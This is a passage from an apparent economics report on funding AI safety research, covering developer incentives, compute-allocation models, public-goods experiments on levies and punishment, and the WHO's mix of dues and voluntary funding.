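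Joint research need not replace a firm's own. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do both at once. Information from the joint work makes their separate work more productive, so the two are again complements. In a market with two firms, joint work makes up between 20 and 80 per cent of all research, and its share is larger when spillovers are larger. This suggests that a shared fund would not simply displace in-house safety teams, although a firm would still need staff who could use what the fund produced.

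All of these models treat research as a way to lower production costs, and they count benefits only to firms and their customers. Like the $100 million total, they leave out the benefits to everyone else safety research protects.

### What private benefit pays for

If private returns differ between kinds of research, they change what firms fund as well as how much. Suppose there are two kinds, and each of the five developers values a total of G million dollars spent on either kind at 10 ln G million dollars. Each dollar a firm spends on the popular kind wins it 60 cents of business from rivals, while each dollar it spends on the unpopular kind loses it 25 cents of business to them. Together, the firms then spend $25 million (10/0.4) on the popular kind and $8 million (10/1.25) on the unpopular one. The group would do best if they spent $50 million on each.

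In their 2024 review of company research, Delaney and colleagues judged how reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the results would affect a company's willingness to do each kind of work. The table summarizes their judgments.

| Kind of research | What the firm gains | What discourages the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback in training | More helpful products and fewer offensive answers | Speculative versions may take years to pay off |
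| Mechanistic interpretability | Easier hiring and ideas for better models | Progress could hasten rules that require explanations |
| Robustness | Customers in high-stakes fields | Published results can help attackers |
| Safety evaluations | Evidence for regulators and influence over the tests | A failed test damages the firm's reputation |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Less exposure to liability for serious accidents | Remedies may make AI agents less capable |
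| Model organisms of misalignment | Little in the near term | Public alarm, new regulation and liability for known dangers |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | Agents that work well together | Nobody may know which firm to blame for a failure |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are safer from the start) | Little while current methods keep improving | A long departure from the methods that earn money now |

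Returns vary a lot even within one row. Reinforcement learning from human feedback improves products quickly, so companies want it. Debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments before a human judge, serves a similar purpose, but in 2024 it was still far from use in products. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that were nearly ready to use.

Building model organisms has something close to a negative private return. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model to study deception may alarm the public and give legislators evidence for new rules. If an accident follows, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent because its own research had shown the danger. But the findings would be valuable to the public and to other developers.

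Companies gain a lot privately from the evaluations they fund, and this can distort the research. A company that writes its own tests can fit them to its working methods, which is harmless, or design them to look rigorous but be easy to pass. Paying outsiders to write the tests only partly solves this problem, because companies may prefer outsiders who write easier ones. Companies could therefore spend heavily on evaluations and still fund too few demanding ones.

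Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design unless others paid for them. A British government research agency was already backing one part of this work, a programme on mathematically guaranteed safety, with £59 million. The predictions are based on judgment rather than spending data, and they leave out the values of managers and staff. Anthropic researchers pioneered model organisms even though, by this analysis, companies have little reason to study them, so incentives don't fully explain what companies research.

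Trout reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of the risks. Competition rewards a firm for preventing frequent accidents that customers notice. But customers can't compare firms on how well they prevent rare catastrophes, and a start-up that must show investors rapid growth may not survive long enough to benefit from having prevented one. Trout therefore expects companies to neglect exploratory research on catastrophic risks even if they spend heavily on making their products reliable.

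The costs of exploratory research make this worse. A firm pays them before it knows whether an idea works, and any success yields mostly knowledge that others can copy. Refining an established training method is a safer investment, because the firm can see how its product will improve. Trout cites experts who doubt that such refinements will be enough for more capable systems, which may need new scientific ideas.

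Firms in an industry also partly share a reputation. Buyers who cannot judge one firm's AI in detail may judge the industry as a whole, and then a careless firm benefits from its competitors' higher standards. A serious accident at any developer could drive customers away from all of them and bring stricter rules. Part of the reputational benefit of preventing catastrophes therefore goes to a firm's rivals, so the private return on that work is lower than the return on fixing visible faults.

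Trout's evidence of neglect is weaker than the argument. It includes news reports of hurried safety tests and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question listed biased AI among its examples, which Trout takes as a sign that the neglect is mainly of catastrophic risks. But the survey measured opinions about priorities, not company spending.

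### How a laboratory divides its computing power

Safety research needs computing power, or compute, as well as money. A frontier developer uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and study safety, so more compute for one use leaves less for the others. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how a developer divides its compute and asks whether the share for safety should come from serving customers or from training.

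The model covers a period of rapid progress that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, with 50 per cent of compute going to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. The risk of catastrophe at each later moment is multiplied by e^−S, so adding 0.69 to S halves all later risk. With s per cent of compute in safety, knowledge grows at ½ + ½√(s/5) times its normal rate, which is the rate when s is 5. Half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute, because the laboratory also learns from studying the models it already has in use. Extra compute has diminishing returns, and doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only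 about a fifth.

A regulator divides the compute to minimise the probability of catastrophe. It may not delay any stage of progress by more than 12 months or take more than a set amount of service from customers. In the main case, customers give up 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received over the 18 months. That is enough for a constant safety share of nearly 15 per cent, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. If the laboratory does much more of the safety work at the start, the same loss of service lowers the probability to 51 per cent, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk at every later stage.

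These figures follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. When the starting probability is 25 per cent, early safety work lowers it to 14 per cent.

Taking compute from capability research instead gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release once the period ends. In the main case, customers are the better source if they will be able to use more than 63.5 per cent of all compute after the period ends. However much customers can use, capability research becomes the better source if it already takes more than 64 per cent of compute. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 per cent of its compute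 spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests taking the compute from capability research. However, that 73 per cent also includes free users and internal use, and the answer changes if customers value extra service differently.

The regulator and the laboratory in this model have no commercial interests, so it describes what a regulator should choose rather than what a developer would choose. This limits what we can learn from it about voluntary funding. Gan does draw one inference about real incentives from Anthropic's use of compute. Anthropic says that demand for compute has exceeded its capacity, yet it keeps a large share for research. It apparently values that research more than the revenue it could earn from the same chips, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. A developer left to itself may therefore protect capability research when it looks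 for compute to spend on safety, while a regulator that also counted the risk of catastrophe would cut capability research first. Anthropic estimates, using rough labels, that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026.

The overlap between safety and capability research also matters in the model. If safety work also speeds up capability research, it sacrifices less progress, so the regulator can require more of it. A regulator that must fix the shares before knowing whether this overlap exists may face a probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than one that knows. Without the overlap, not knowing how well safety research works raises that probability by at most 0.28 points.

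### Whether private benefit makes a levy unnecessary

These models support a strong case against levies. Rivalry over customers and staff may already bring safety spending close to the total that is best for the industry. Where it does not, the government would only need to let developers set up joint research. The theory predicts that this would raise spending on work with large spillovers, and it might also make the developers' own research more productive.

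The danger that developers share may also encourage them to fund safety research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two equally advanced firms can both choose to pause if their models are not too far beyond what safety research can handle. A firm with enough at stake to pause might also pay for research.

A levy could leave firms worse off without adding any research. Suppose the five developers give $50 million voluntarily because each dollar brings them 60 cents of new value, and that money paid through a levy brings them no such value. A levy of $30 million would then reduce voluntary giving to $20 million. The total would still be $50 million, but the firms would lose $18 million in private gains. A levy would have to exceed $50 million to add any research, compared with $20 million in the basic example. The outcome would be less extreme if private returns shrank as a firm gave more,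 because some voluntary giving would then continue alongside the levy.

This argument is convincing about small levies and about research that firms want for their own products, but much less convincing about the total that would be best for the public. For voluntary funding to reach $1,000 million through rivalry, each developer would have to get back 98 cents of every dollar it gave. If the returns are new value, no rate of return closes the proportional gap between voluntary funding and the best total, because a higher return also raises the amount of research worth doing.

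Firms can also get many of the private benefits without sharing anything, so high private returns may lead to large safety budgets but little shared safety research. Goodwill from regulators depends on the prospect of regulation, so it may fade if a government promises to leave the matter to the firms. Trout makes a related point about the American nuclear industry, where scholars have argued that the constant threat of stricter rules keeps self-regulation working.

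When firms share a danger, each has only part of the incentive it should have to avoid it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories racing for a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy the prospects of all three, but each counts only its own share of that loss when choosing its speed. The period of rapid progress lasts 18 months when the laboratories race, and would last 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. Because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories choose to put half of their compute into capability research, the model measures what they lose by racing but does not prove that they would race.

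The same model implies a limit on what any safety fund could achieve. If a rule made every laboratory put 25 per cent of its compute into safety but the laboratories continued to race, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. Under the common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4 per cent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* likewise finds that firms may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. More money for research, whether from pledges or a levy, would not remove the reasons to race.

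The better argument for a levy is that it can fund research that brings firms little or no private return. In the example with two kinds of research, the firms spend $25 million on the popular kind and $8 million on the unpopular kind. If a fund split a $20 million levy equally between the two, the firms would cut their own spending by $18 million, so total spending would rise by only $2 million. If the fund spent all $20 million on the unpopular kind, the firms would cut only the $8 million they had been giving to it, and total spending would rise by $12 million.

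## Laboratory experiments on giving, sanctions and voted taxes

Economic theory predicts that contributors to a public good will give too little, and that a small levy will mostly replace what they would have given anyway. Economists have tested both predictions by paying people to play games in which they can give money to a common project. The experimenter decides what the project is worth to each player, so can easily see how far the players fall short of the best total.

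### Four players with twenty tokens each

Most of these experiments use some version of the same game. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used, each of four players receives 20 tokens, which are worth cash at the end. The players decide at the same time how many tokens to keep and how many to put into the project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including any who gave nothing. A player who gives g tokens therefore earns

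20 − g + 0.4 × (tokens given by all four players).

A player who gives one token gets 0.4 back, but the group as a whole gets 1.6. The table shows what one player earns by keeping or giving all their tokens.

| What the other three players do | Earnings from keeping all 20 | Earnings from giving all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 20 | 8 |
| Give everything | 44 | 32 |

In either case, a player earns 12 tokens more by keeping everything. But each player earns 32 tokens if all four give everything, compared with only 20 if all four keep everything.

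Players in this game have less reason to give than the five developers in the earlier example, who each found the first few million dollars of research worth paying for alone. Here players lose money on even the first token they give, so those who care only about their own earnings should give nothing.

### How much people give

Real players usually give about half of their tokens at first, and less as the rounds go by. When Fehr and Gächter kept players in the same group for ten rounds, they gave an average of 7.5 tokens a round, but only 3.2 in the last round, when 53 per cent gave nothing.

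Results depend heavily on the details of the game. After surveying the early experiments, Ledyard (1995) concluded that many factors affected giving and interacted in unknown ways, and that "nothing is known for sure". Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, later pooled 27 studies with 711 groups of players. Groups gave more when each token contributed returned more to each player, when players could talk to each other, and when they stayed in the same group. Frontier developers can talk, within the limits of competition law, and they meet the same few rivals every year, so they resemble the more generous groups in these two ways.

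Their small number may matter less than Olson's theory suggests. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) found that larger groups did worse when the return to each player fell as the group grew. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) separated the two effects by comparing groups of 4 to 100 players with the individual return held fixed. When each token contributed returned 0.3 to every player, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best total than groups of 4 and 10, according to a summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*. When it returned 0.75, size made no significant difference. At a return of 0.3, a token is worth 1.2 in total to a group of 4 but 30 to a group of 100, which may be why the large groups gave more.

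Players also differ. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked people how much they would give for each average amount the others might give. Half were conditional cooperators, who would give more if the others gave more. A third were free riders.

This mixture can explain why giving declines, because one free rider can nearly end it even when the other players are willing to continue. Suppose three of four players each give the average of what the other players gave in the previous round, and the fourth always gives nothing. If the three start by giving 10 tokens each, they each give 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 1.3 in the sixth.

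Economists disagree about how much of the decline this explains, since players might instead be learning that free riding earns them more. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) cite evidence that learning is not the whole explanation. When Andreoni restarted a game, players who had stopped cooperating started cooperating again. Andreoni later attributed the decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness". Under either explanation, a generous first round of pledges from developers would be weak evidence that the pledges will last.

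### Punishing free riders

Fehr and Gächter then let players punish each other. After each round, players saw what the others had given and could assign them points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round and cost the punisher tokens, from 1 for a single point to 30 for ten. A selfish player would not pay to punish someone they will never meet again, so the threat should have had no effect.

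The effect was very large. The table shows the average number of tokens, out of 20, that the 112 participants gave.

| Groups | Punishment possible? | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| New group every round | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New group every round | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Same group throughout | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Players mostly punished those who gave less than the group's average, and punished them more the further below it they gave. In groups that stayed together, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of that round's earnings. By the last round, 82.5 per cent of the players in these groups gave all their tokens.

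High contributions do not guarantee high earnings, because both the punisher and the punished lose money. In the largest test of this, *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026) varied 14 features of the game across 360 versions with 7,100 participants. Depending on the version, the option to punish raised the players' welfare by as much as 43 per cent or lowered it by as much as 44 per cent. *Punishment strategies across societies* recounts how punishment has damaged cooperation in less cooperative societies, where some players punish those who give the most.

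Developers are unlikely to police each other in this way. Fehr and Gächter attribute much of the punishment to anger, which probably influences a company's board less than it influences a student who has just lost money. A developer that stops contributing because a rival has stopped also punishes the rival, but only by reducing the shared research. Under a levy, the state would enforce contributions.

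### A tax that pays for the public good

An experiment on crowding out needs a game in which even selfish players give something, because a tax cannot reduce gifts that are already zero. *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) used such a game, with groups of three players who each had seven tokens. Selfish players would each give three tokens, while the group would do best if each gave six. Some players paid a tax of two tokens each, which went to the public good. If the tax had crowded out giving completely, these players would each have cut their own gifts by two tokens.

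In Andreoni's experiment, players who were taxed 2 tokens cut their voluntary giving by less than the tax. Untaxed players gave an average of 2.78 tokens. Taxed players contributed an average of 3.35 tokens including the tax, so they gave 1.35 voluntarily. The tax therefore displaced 1.43 tokens of giving, or 71.5 per cent of the tax. Andreoni regrouped the players after every four rounds. In the last round with each group, when players had least reason to build up goodwill, crowding out rose to 84 per cent.

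Part of the increase in the total was automatic, because the tax ruled out giving nothing or a single token, which made up about 16 per cent of untaxed choices. If the tax had raised those choices to two tokens and changed nothing else, the average would have risen by about 0.25 tokens, almost half of the 0.57 that Andreoni observed. But taxed players also made more large contributions, which the tax did not require. They gave four tokens or more 39 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for untaxed players. Andreoni's explanation is that people who like to give also dislike being exploited, and the tax assured them that everyone else would pay something.

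Later experiments found more crowding out. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, repeated Andreoni's experiment and found that a tax imposed on the players reduced their voluntary contributions by almost the full amount of the tax. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* compared different levels of tax and mixed the groups after every round. Its results were consistent with complete crowding out in two of three comparisons, but not in the one most like Andreoni's.

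In laboratory experiments, a tax smaller than what people already give reduces their voluntary giving by 70 to 100 per cent of the tax. This supports the theoretical concern about small levies on developers. Andreoni's tax was below the three tokens that selfish players would have given, so his experiment does not test a levy that takes more than firms would have given, for which the case is stronger.

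### Joining a scheme that binds its members

An industry can agree to bind itself to a levy without a government imposing one. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied whether players would do so, using the game with four players and 20 tokens. At the start of each round, every player said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to give all 20 tokens. The volunteers then learned how many of them there were and voted on whether to form the organisation, which required a unanimous vote. It cost 2 tokens, shared among its members. Outsiders could give whatever they liked.

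Outsiders earn a great deal under such a scheme. The table shows earnings when each token returns 0.4 to every player and outsiders give nothing.

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| Two | 15 | 36 |
| Three | 23.3 | 44 |
| Four | 31.5 | – |

Three members are better off than with no organisation, so three selfish players would form one and let the fourth free ride. But when exactly three players volunteered, they formed the organisation only 23 per cent of the time, and each gave up 3.3 tokens when they didn't. When all four volunteered, they formed it 69 per cent of the time, rising to 94 per cent in the last five of the 20 rounds. Of the 95 organisations formed, 79 included everyone.

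Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to fairness, since members resented an outsider who would earn nearly twice as much. Members may also have been bargaining. The same four people played all 20 rounds together, so three volunteers might have refused to go ahead in the hope of making the fourth join next time.

The option to form an organisation raised average giving from 5.0 to 10.6 tokens, even though players used it in only 43 per cent of rounds. The effect was clearest in the last round, when players gave 11 tokens with the option and 0.7 without it. When the public good was more valuable, returning 0.65 per token, players already gave 12.4 tokens without the option. Adding it raised giving only to 14.1, a difference that could have been due to chance. In that version, players who had the option but failed to form an organisation gave 8.5 tokens, less than the 12.4 given by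 players who never had it.

An agreement among most frontier developers could therefore fail even if every member would gain from it, because the members would not accept one large rival staying out. Kosfeld and colleagues draw a parallel with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which an Australian minister expected to fail after the United States withdrew. A national levy does not need unanimity, but it has the same weakness if it cannot cover a major developer abroad.

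### Voting for fines

A majority can also vote to bind everyone, including those who object. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran gave this choice to 52 groups of five in Copenhagen in *Self-Organization for Collective Action* (2011), a working paper they published in revised form in 2014. Each player again had 20 tokens, and each token given returned 0.4 to every group member, so the players would earn 40 tokens each if all gave everything and 20 if nobody gave.

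Groups voted several times between three arrangements: no sanctions, letting players punish each other, and a formal scheme that fined players for every token they kept. Under the formal scheme, every player also paid a fixed cost in every round. Players gained 0.6 by keeping a token, so a fine of 0.8 per token made giving everything the most profitable choice, while a fine of 0.4 did not. The table shows the first vote between fines and no sanctions.

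| Fine per token kept | Fixed cost per player | Groups that chose fines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 tokens | Over 70% |
| 0.4 | 2 tokens | Nearly 60% |
| 0.8 | 8 tokens | Under 20% |
| 0.4 | 8 tokens | Under 10% |

Voters cared more about what the scheme cost than about whether the fine was large enough to work, though each row covers only 12 to 14 groups. In theory they should have accepted the strong fine even at a cost of 8, since they would then earn 32 tokens each rather than 20.

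Their refusal made sense because players gave some of their tokens even without sanctions. In the groups that could have had the strong but expensive fine, players without it gave about 11 tokens and earned 31. With the fine, which worked almost perfectly, players gave about 19 tokens and earned 39, but the fixed cost reduced their earnings to 31, leaving them no better off.

The same comparison applies to a levy on developers, who may already give much more than theory predicts for selfish firms. A levy has one advantage over the fines in the experiment, because its revenue pays for research, while the money from those fines went to no one.

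Groups came to favour informal sanctions, in which members punish each other, more as they gained experience. In the last vote between the two kinds of sanction, 57 per cent of groups chose the formal scheme when it was both strong and cheap. In the other three versions, most groups chose informal sanctions, and Markussen and colleagues stress in the published article that these groups were surprisingly successful at using them. In *State or Nature?*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014) let players set the terms of the formal scheme. Such schemes were popular and worked well when they had no up-front cost.

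Voting itself may also help. Markussen and colleagues compared groups that had chosen their rules with groups that had the same rules imposed on them. Both informal punishment and fines too weak to deter free riding appeared to work better when the group had chosen them. A vote might show that most members intend to cooperate, which would encourage conditional cooperators. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann let players vote on a tax and likewise found that a player's vote predicted well how much that player then gave voluntarily. The effect may be smaller for a strictly enforced levy, since firms would have to pay it regardless of their views.

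### Students, firms and rivals

The participants in these experiments decided alone, and many were students. Those in Fehr and Gächter's study earned about $34 for two hours. At a frontier developer, executives and a board make the decision, with millions of dollars at stake.

The difference probably lowers giving. In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995), Andreoni estimated that about half of all cooperation came from people who understood that they would earn more by free riding but gave anyway out of some form of kindness. Managers who spend shareholders' money have less freedom to be kind, and companies with finance departments are less likely to give by mistake. However, most of these players were anonymous, while the public can see what a developer pledges. A developer may therefore give to attract customers or staff, a motive that the experiments deliberately excluded.

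Adding a private reward for giving would make the game more like the situation developers face. Lancker et al. (2025) point out that such a reward makes giving cheaper but may weaken the warm glow people get from an unselfish act. That should matter less for companies, since warm glow motivates them less.

Developers are also unequal, while the players in the main experiments had identical stakes. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) cite several experiments in which groups reached the best outcome less often when the public good was worth more to some members than to others. This is consistent with theory, which predicts difficulty in agreeing on shares. But in an experiment by Brookshire and colleagues, described by Andreoni, giving one player a much larger share of the benefit raised total contributions and encouraged others to contribute. Under the simplest theory, the players with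 smaller shares would have left that player to pay for everything.

Competition is the most important difference, because players in the standard game keep what they earn however much the others earn. Suppose each player in the four-player game also lost a quarter of a token for every token they fell behind the average of the other three. Giving a token costs the giver 0.6 and pays each of the others 0.4, so the giver would fall behind by a full token and the cost of giving would rise from 0.6 to 0.85. If all four gave equally, nobody would fall behind and each would still earn 32 tokens. Rivalry would therefore make voluntary giving less attractive without making a binding scheme less valuable.

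Rivalry could also lead members to punish generous contributors. In a questionnaire after Fehr and Gächter's experiment, some players said they had done this to earn more than the people they punished. Firms that compete for the same customers would have a stronger motive to do so.

These differences limit what the experiments can show. Laboratory experiments are good at isolating the direction of an effect because the experimenter can change one rule at a time. They support three of the theory's predictions: voluntary giving falls short of the best total, a small tax displaces much of what people already give, and a scheme that binds everyone raises contributions. But even the direction of an effect can depend on the setting. In Alsobay and colleagues' study, punishment produced gains in some settings and losses in others.

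The size of an effect depends heavily on numbers the experimenter chose. The option to form an organisation doubled giving when each token returned 0.4 but raised it by only 14 per cent when each returned 0.65, and nobody knows the equivalent return for safety research. Estimates of crowding out vary just as much. Andreoni's laboratory estimate of 71.5 per cent is far above the 5 to 28 per cent he cites from studies of real charities and public radio, where sympathy and social pressure also affect giving. A levy of $10 million would add about $2.9 million to shared safety research at the laboratory rate, and between $7.2 million and $9.5 million at the rates from those studies.

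## Assessed and voluntary funding of international organisations

International organisations raise money through both compulsory and voluntary contributions, often for the same work. Compulsory payments, called *assessed contributions* or dues, resemble a levy because a formula sets them and every member must pay. Many governments also make voluntary contributions, which resemble pledges. As with frontier developers, a few large contributors provide much of the money. Unlike participants in laboratory experiments, they make decisions with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

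### The United Nations scale

The United Nations (UN) divides its regular budget among its members roughly in proportion to national income. It starts with each country's share of the total income of all members, then gives discounts to countries with heavy foreign debts or low income per person. Under the terms the UN General Assembly set for 2025 to 2027, a country whose income per person is below the average for all members gets a discount equal to 80 per cent of the gap. Suppose a country earns 1 per cent of the total income and its income per person is half the average. The gap is 50 per cent, so the discount is 40 per cent. The country's share falls to 0.6 per cent, and richer members make up the difference.

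No member pays less than 0.001 per cent or more than 22 per cent of the total, and none of the least developed countries pays more than 0.01 per cent.

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, uses the same scale with small adjustments for differences in membership. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025) lists what each country would owe for 2026. The smallest members owe $6,890 each. Bangladesh, at the limit for the least developed countries, owes $68,900, the same as Albania. China owes $137.8 million. The United States, the only country at the 22 per cent ceiling, would owe about $152 million.

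The main penalty for not paying is losing the right to vote. A UN member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach the total of its dues for the previous two full years, unless the Assembly accepts that it could not pay. The World Health Assembly can also suspend the vote of a WHO member that is behind on its dues.

### How dues shrank as a share of WHO's budget

WHO began with a budget of about $15 million, most of it from dues paid by 61 governments, according to WHO's *Rationale for an increase in assessed contributions* (2022). People's Health Movement (2018), a network of health activists, reports that dues still supplied three-quarters of the budget in 1971. By the two-year budget for 2020–21, dues supplied less than a sixth.

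| Period | WHO budget | Share from dues |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | About $15 million | Most |
| 1971 | $100 million | 75% |
| 2020–21 | $5.8 billion | 16% |
| 2024–25 | $6.8 billion | 17% |

WHO says its members capped their dues, which then fell in real terms while earmarked donations replaced them. Third World Network, an advocacy group, blames a few high-income countries, which it says have held dues down since the 1980s.

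When dues supplied 16 per cent of WHO's budget, member states provided nearly 60 per cent in total. They gave more than twice as much voluntarily as they paid in dues, so they were not simply trying to save money. They apparently preferred to decide which parts of WHO's work they paid for. National rules also require many government donors to tie their gifts to their own country's priorities, so some had little choice about restricting them.

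### Earmarked money and unfunded work

Most voluntary money for WHO is *earmarked*, meaning the donor restricts it to a particular project, place or subject. According to Think Global Health, WHO had revenue of $3.1 billion in 2025, of which 83 per cent was voluntary. Of the voluntary money that supported its main budget, WHO could use only 8 per cent freely or within a broad theme.

Earmarking can leave an organisation short of money for some tasks even when it has enough in total. In 2020–21 WHO raised 99 per cent of what it had budgeted, yet individual offices and programmes had shortfalls totalling $615 million. The table shows some of its goals for that period.

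| Goal | Money raised, as a share of budget | Sum of shortfalls ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Better access to essential health services | 131% | 181 |
| Detecting and responding to health emergencies | 87% | 54 |
| Preventing epidemics and pandemics | 84% | 61 |
| Preparing countries for health emergencies | 73% | 48 |
| Reducing risk factors for disease | 64% | 31 |
| Healthy settings and health in all policies | 47% | 16 |

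WHO's best-funded goal also had the largest shortfalls. Headquarters had almost twice what it had budgeted for that goal, but it could not simply move the surplus to offices that were short. During the pandemic, work on preventing and preparing for pandemics was underfunded.

This resembles the earlier example in which developers fund popular research and neglect the rest. WHO's own budget is better evidence of the funding rule's effect than a comparison with a body funded only by donations, since dues and donations support the same organisation in the same years. A comparison between the two bodies would not show that the funding rule is responsible, because donors may find vaccines, for example, more appealing than technical standards.

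Even this comparison is imperfect. WHO's managers direct flexible money towards the gaps, so the gaps would probably be larger without dues. Donors may also choose popular projects partly because they expect dues to cover the others. The shortfalls are measured against plans that members approved without having to pay for them. Between 2017 and 2021 WHO's governing bodies passed 396 resolutions and decisions with an estimated cost of $12.3 billion, but attached no money to them. If members had had to raise their dues to pay for the unfunded work, they might have left some of it out of the budget. WHO compiled these figures to argue for higher dues, so it had no reason to emphasise these problems.

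The evidence that dues make planning easier is more straightforward. Devex's *WHO grapples with deepening funding shortfall* describes an early outlook for 2026–27, when WHO had over $1 billion in dues, $147 million carried forward from 2025 and only $233 million in signed donor agreements. Dues therefore made up about three-quarters of the money WHO could plan with, although they would cover only about a quarter of the $4.2 billion budget. More voluntary money arrived later, and UN News (2026) reported that WHO had raised about 85 per cent of what it needed by February 2026.

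Donations also cost more to manage. WHO received 191 separate contributions for a single goal, access to essential health services, and staff had to negotiate and report on each one. Despite having many donors, WHO still depended on a few. The five largest voluntary donors provided between 30 and 60 per cent of the money for its various goals, so losing one would leave a gap that WHO could not quickly fill.

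### Higher dues and the American withdrawal

In 2022 WHO's members agreed to raise dues gradually until they covered half of the core budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. An independent panel that reviewed the response to COVID-19 had asked for two-thirds. Devex's *WHO pleads for 20% funding increase as some countries push back* puts the target at $2.182 billion. Members approved a first rise of 20 per cent in 2023 and a second in May 2025 (WHO, 2025).

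Between the two votes, in January 2025, the United States announced that it would leave. Health Policy Watch reported that the country had been due to provide $750.9 million for 2024–25: $260.6 million in dues and $490.3 million in voluntary contributions. It did not pay the dues, and it suspended its voluntary contributions.

WHO decided not to charge other members for the 22 per cent of dues that the United States had stopped paying. Under what it called the "78% model", it calculated everyone's dues as if the United States were still paying and planned to spend only the other 78 per cent.

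| Annual dues | Including the United States ($ million) | Excluding the United States ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 574 | 448 |
| 2026, after the 20 per cent rise | 689 | 537 |

The second rise was worth about $90 million a year from the remaining members, but it did not make up for the loss of the American share, and WHO expected less from dues in 2026 than it had charged in 2025. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told its board that the organisation would have been in a far worse position without the increase, and the figures support this.

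Dues should cover about 26 per cent of WHO's $4.2 billion core budget for 2026–27, partly because WHO cut that budget from $5.3 billion. WHO also budgets about $2 billion for emergencies and polio, which it funds through separate appeals. With that included, dues cover about 17 per cent of the total, the same as in 2024–25. To reach the 2022 target, the remaining members would have to pay about twice what they do now. In May 2027 they will decide on the next rise.

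China bears more than half of the latest $90 million rise in WHO's dues. Its bill rose by $50 million because its economy had grown, which raised its share of the dues from 15.3 to 20.0 per cent. Brazil's bill fell despite the overall rise because its share dropped from 2.0 to 1.4 per cent. China resisted the increase, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*.

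*Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* (Anderson, 2025) reported that China promised WHO $500 million at the assembly that approved the increase. China has since become the largest payer of dues, but The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) found that its voluntary donations were still low in 2025. The dues formula raised China's contribution as its income grew, whereas donations would not have risen automatically.

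The withdrawal severely affected WHO's staffing and finances. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts*, reported that WHO would lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. In May 2026 its core budget was still $420 million, or 10 per cent, short, although the European Union's representative put the gap at 15 per cent. A reserve for the first days of an outbreak held less than $20 million, against a target of $100 million.

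Dues were no safer than donations in this case, because the United States stopped paying both. WHO was vulnerable because it depended on one country. The 22 per cent ceiling on dues only partly limited that dependence, since most American money had been voluntary.

UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, deals with non-member countries differently. It multiplies most members' UN rates by a common factor so that members together cover its whole budget. For 2026–27 this would have pushed one member's share above the 22 per cent ceiling, so the agency capped that share and recalculated the factor for the others. This protects the budget, but members pay more when other countries are absent, which might encourage more of them to leave. If a developer subject to a levy moved abroad, those running the levy would also have to choose between charging the remaining developers more and collecting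 less.

### Arrears, lost votes and leaving

Members often pay late even when they have no plans to leave. WHO collected 70 per cent of its dues for 2025, leaving $184 million unpaid. The United States owed three-quarters of that, but 46 other countries failed to pay on time. Excluding the United States, the collection rate was about 90 per cent.

The Pan American Health Organization, which serves as WHO's regional office for the Americas, has a worse record of collecting contributions. Its members owed $218.3 million at the start of 2026, including debts from earlier years. By the end of June they had paid $39.6 million, or 18 per cent, according to PAHO's *Statement of Assessed Contributions Due from Member States* (2026).

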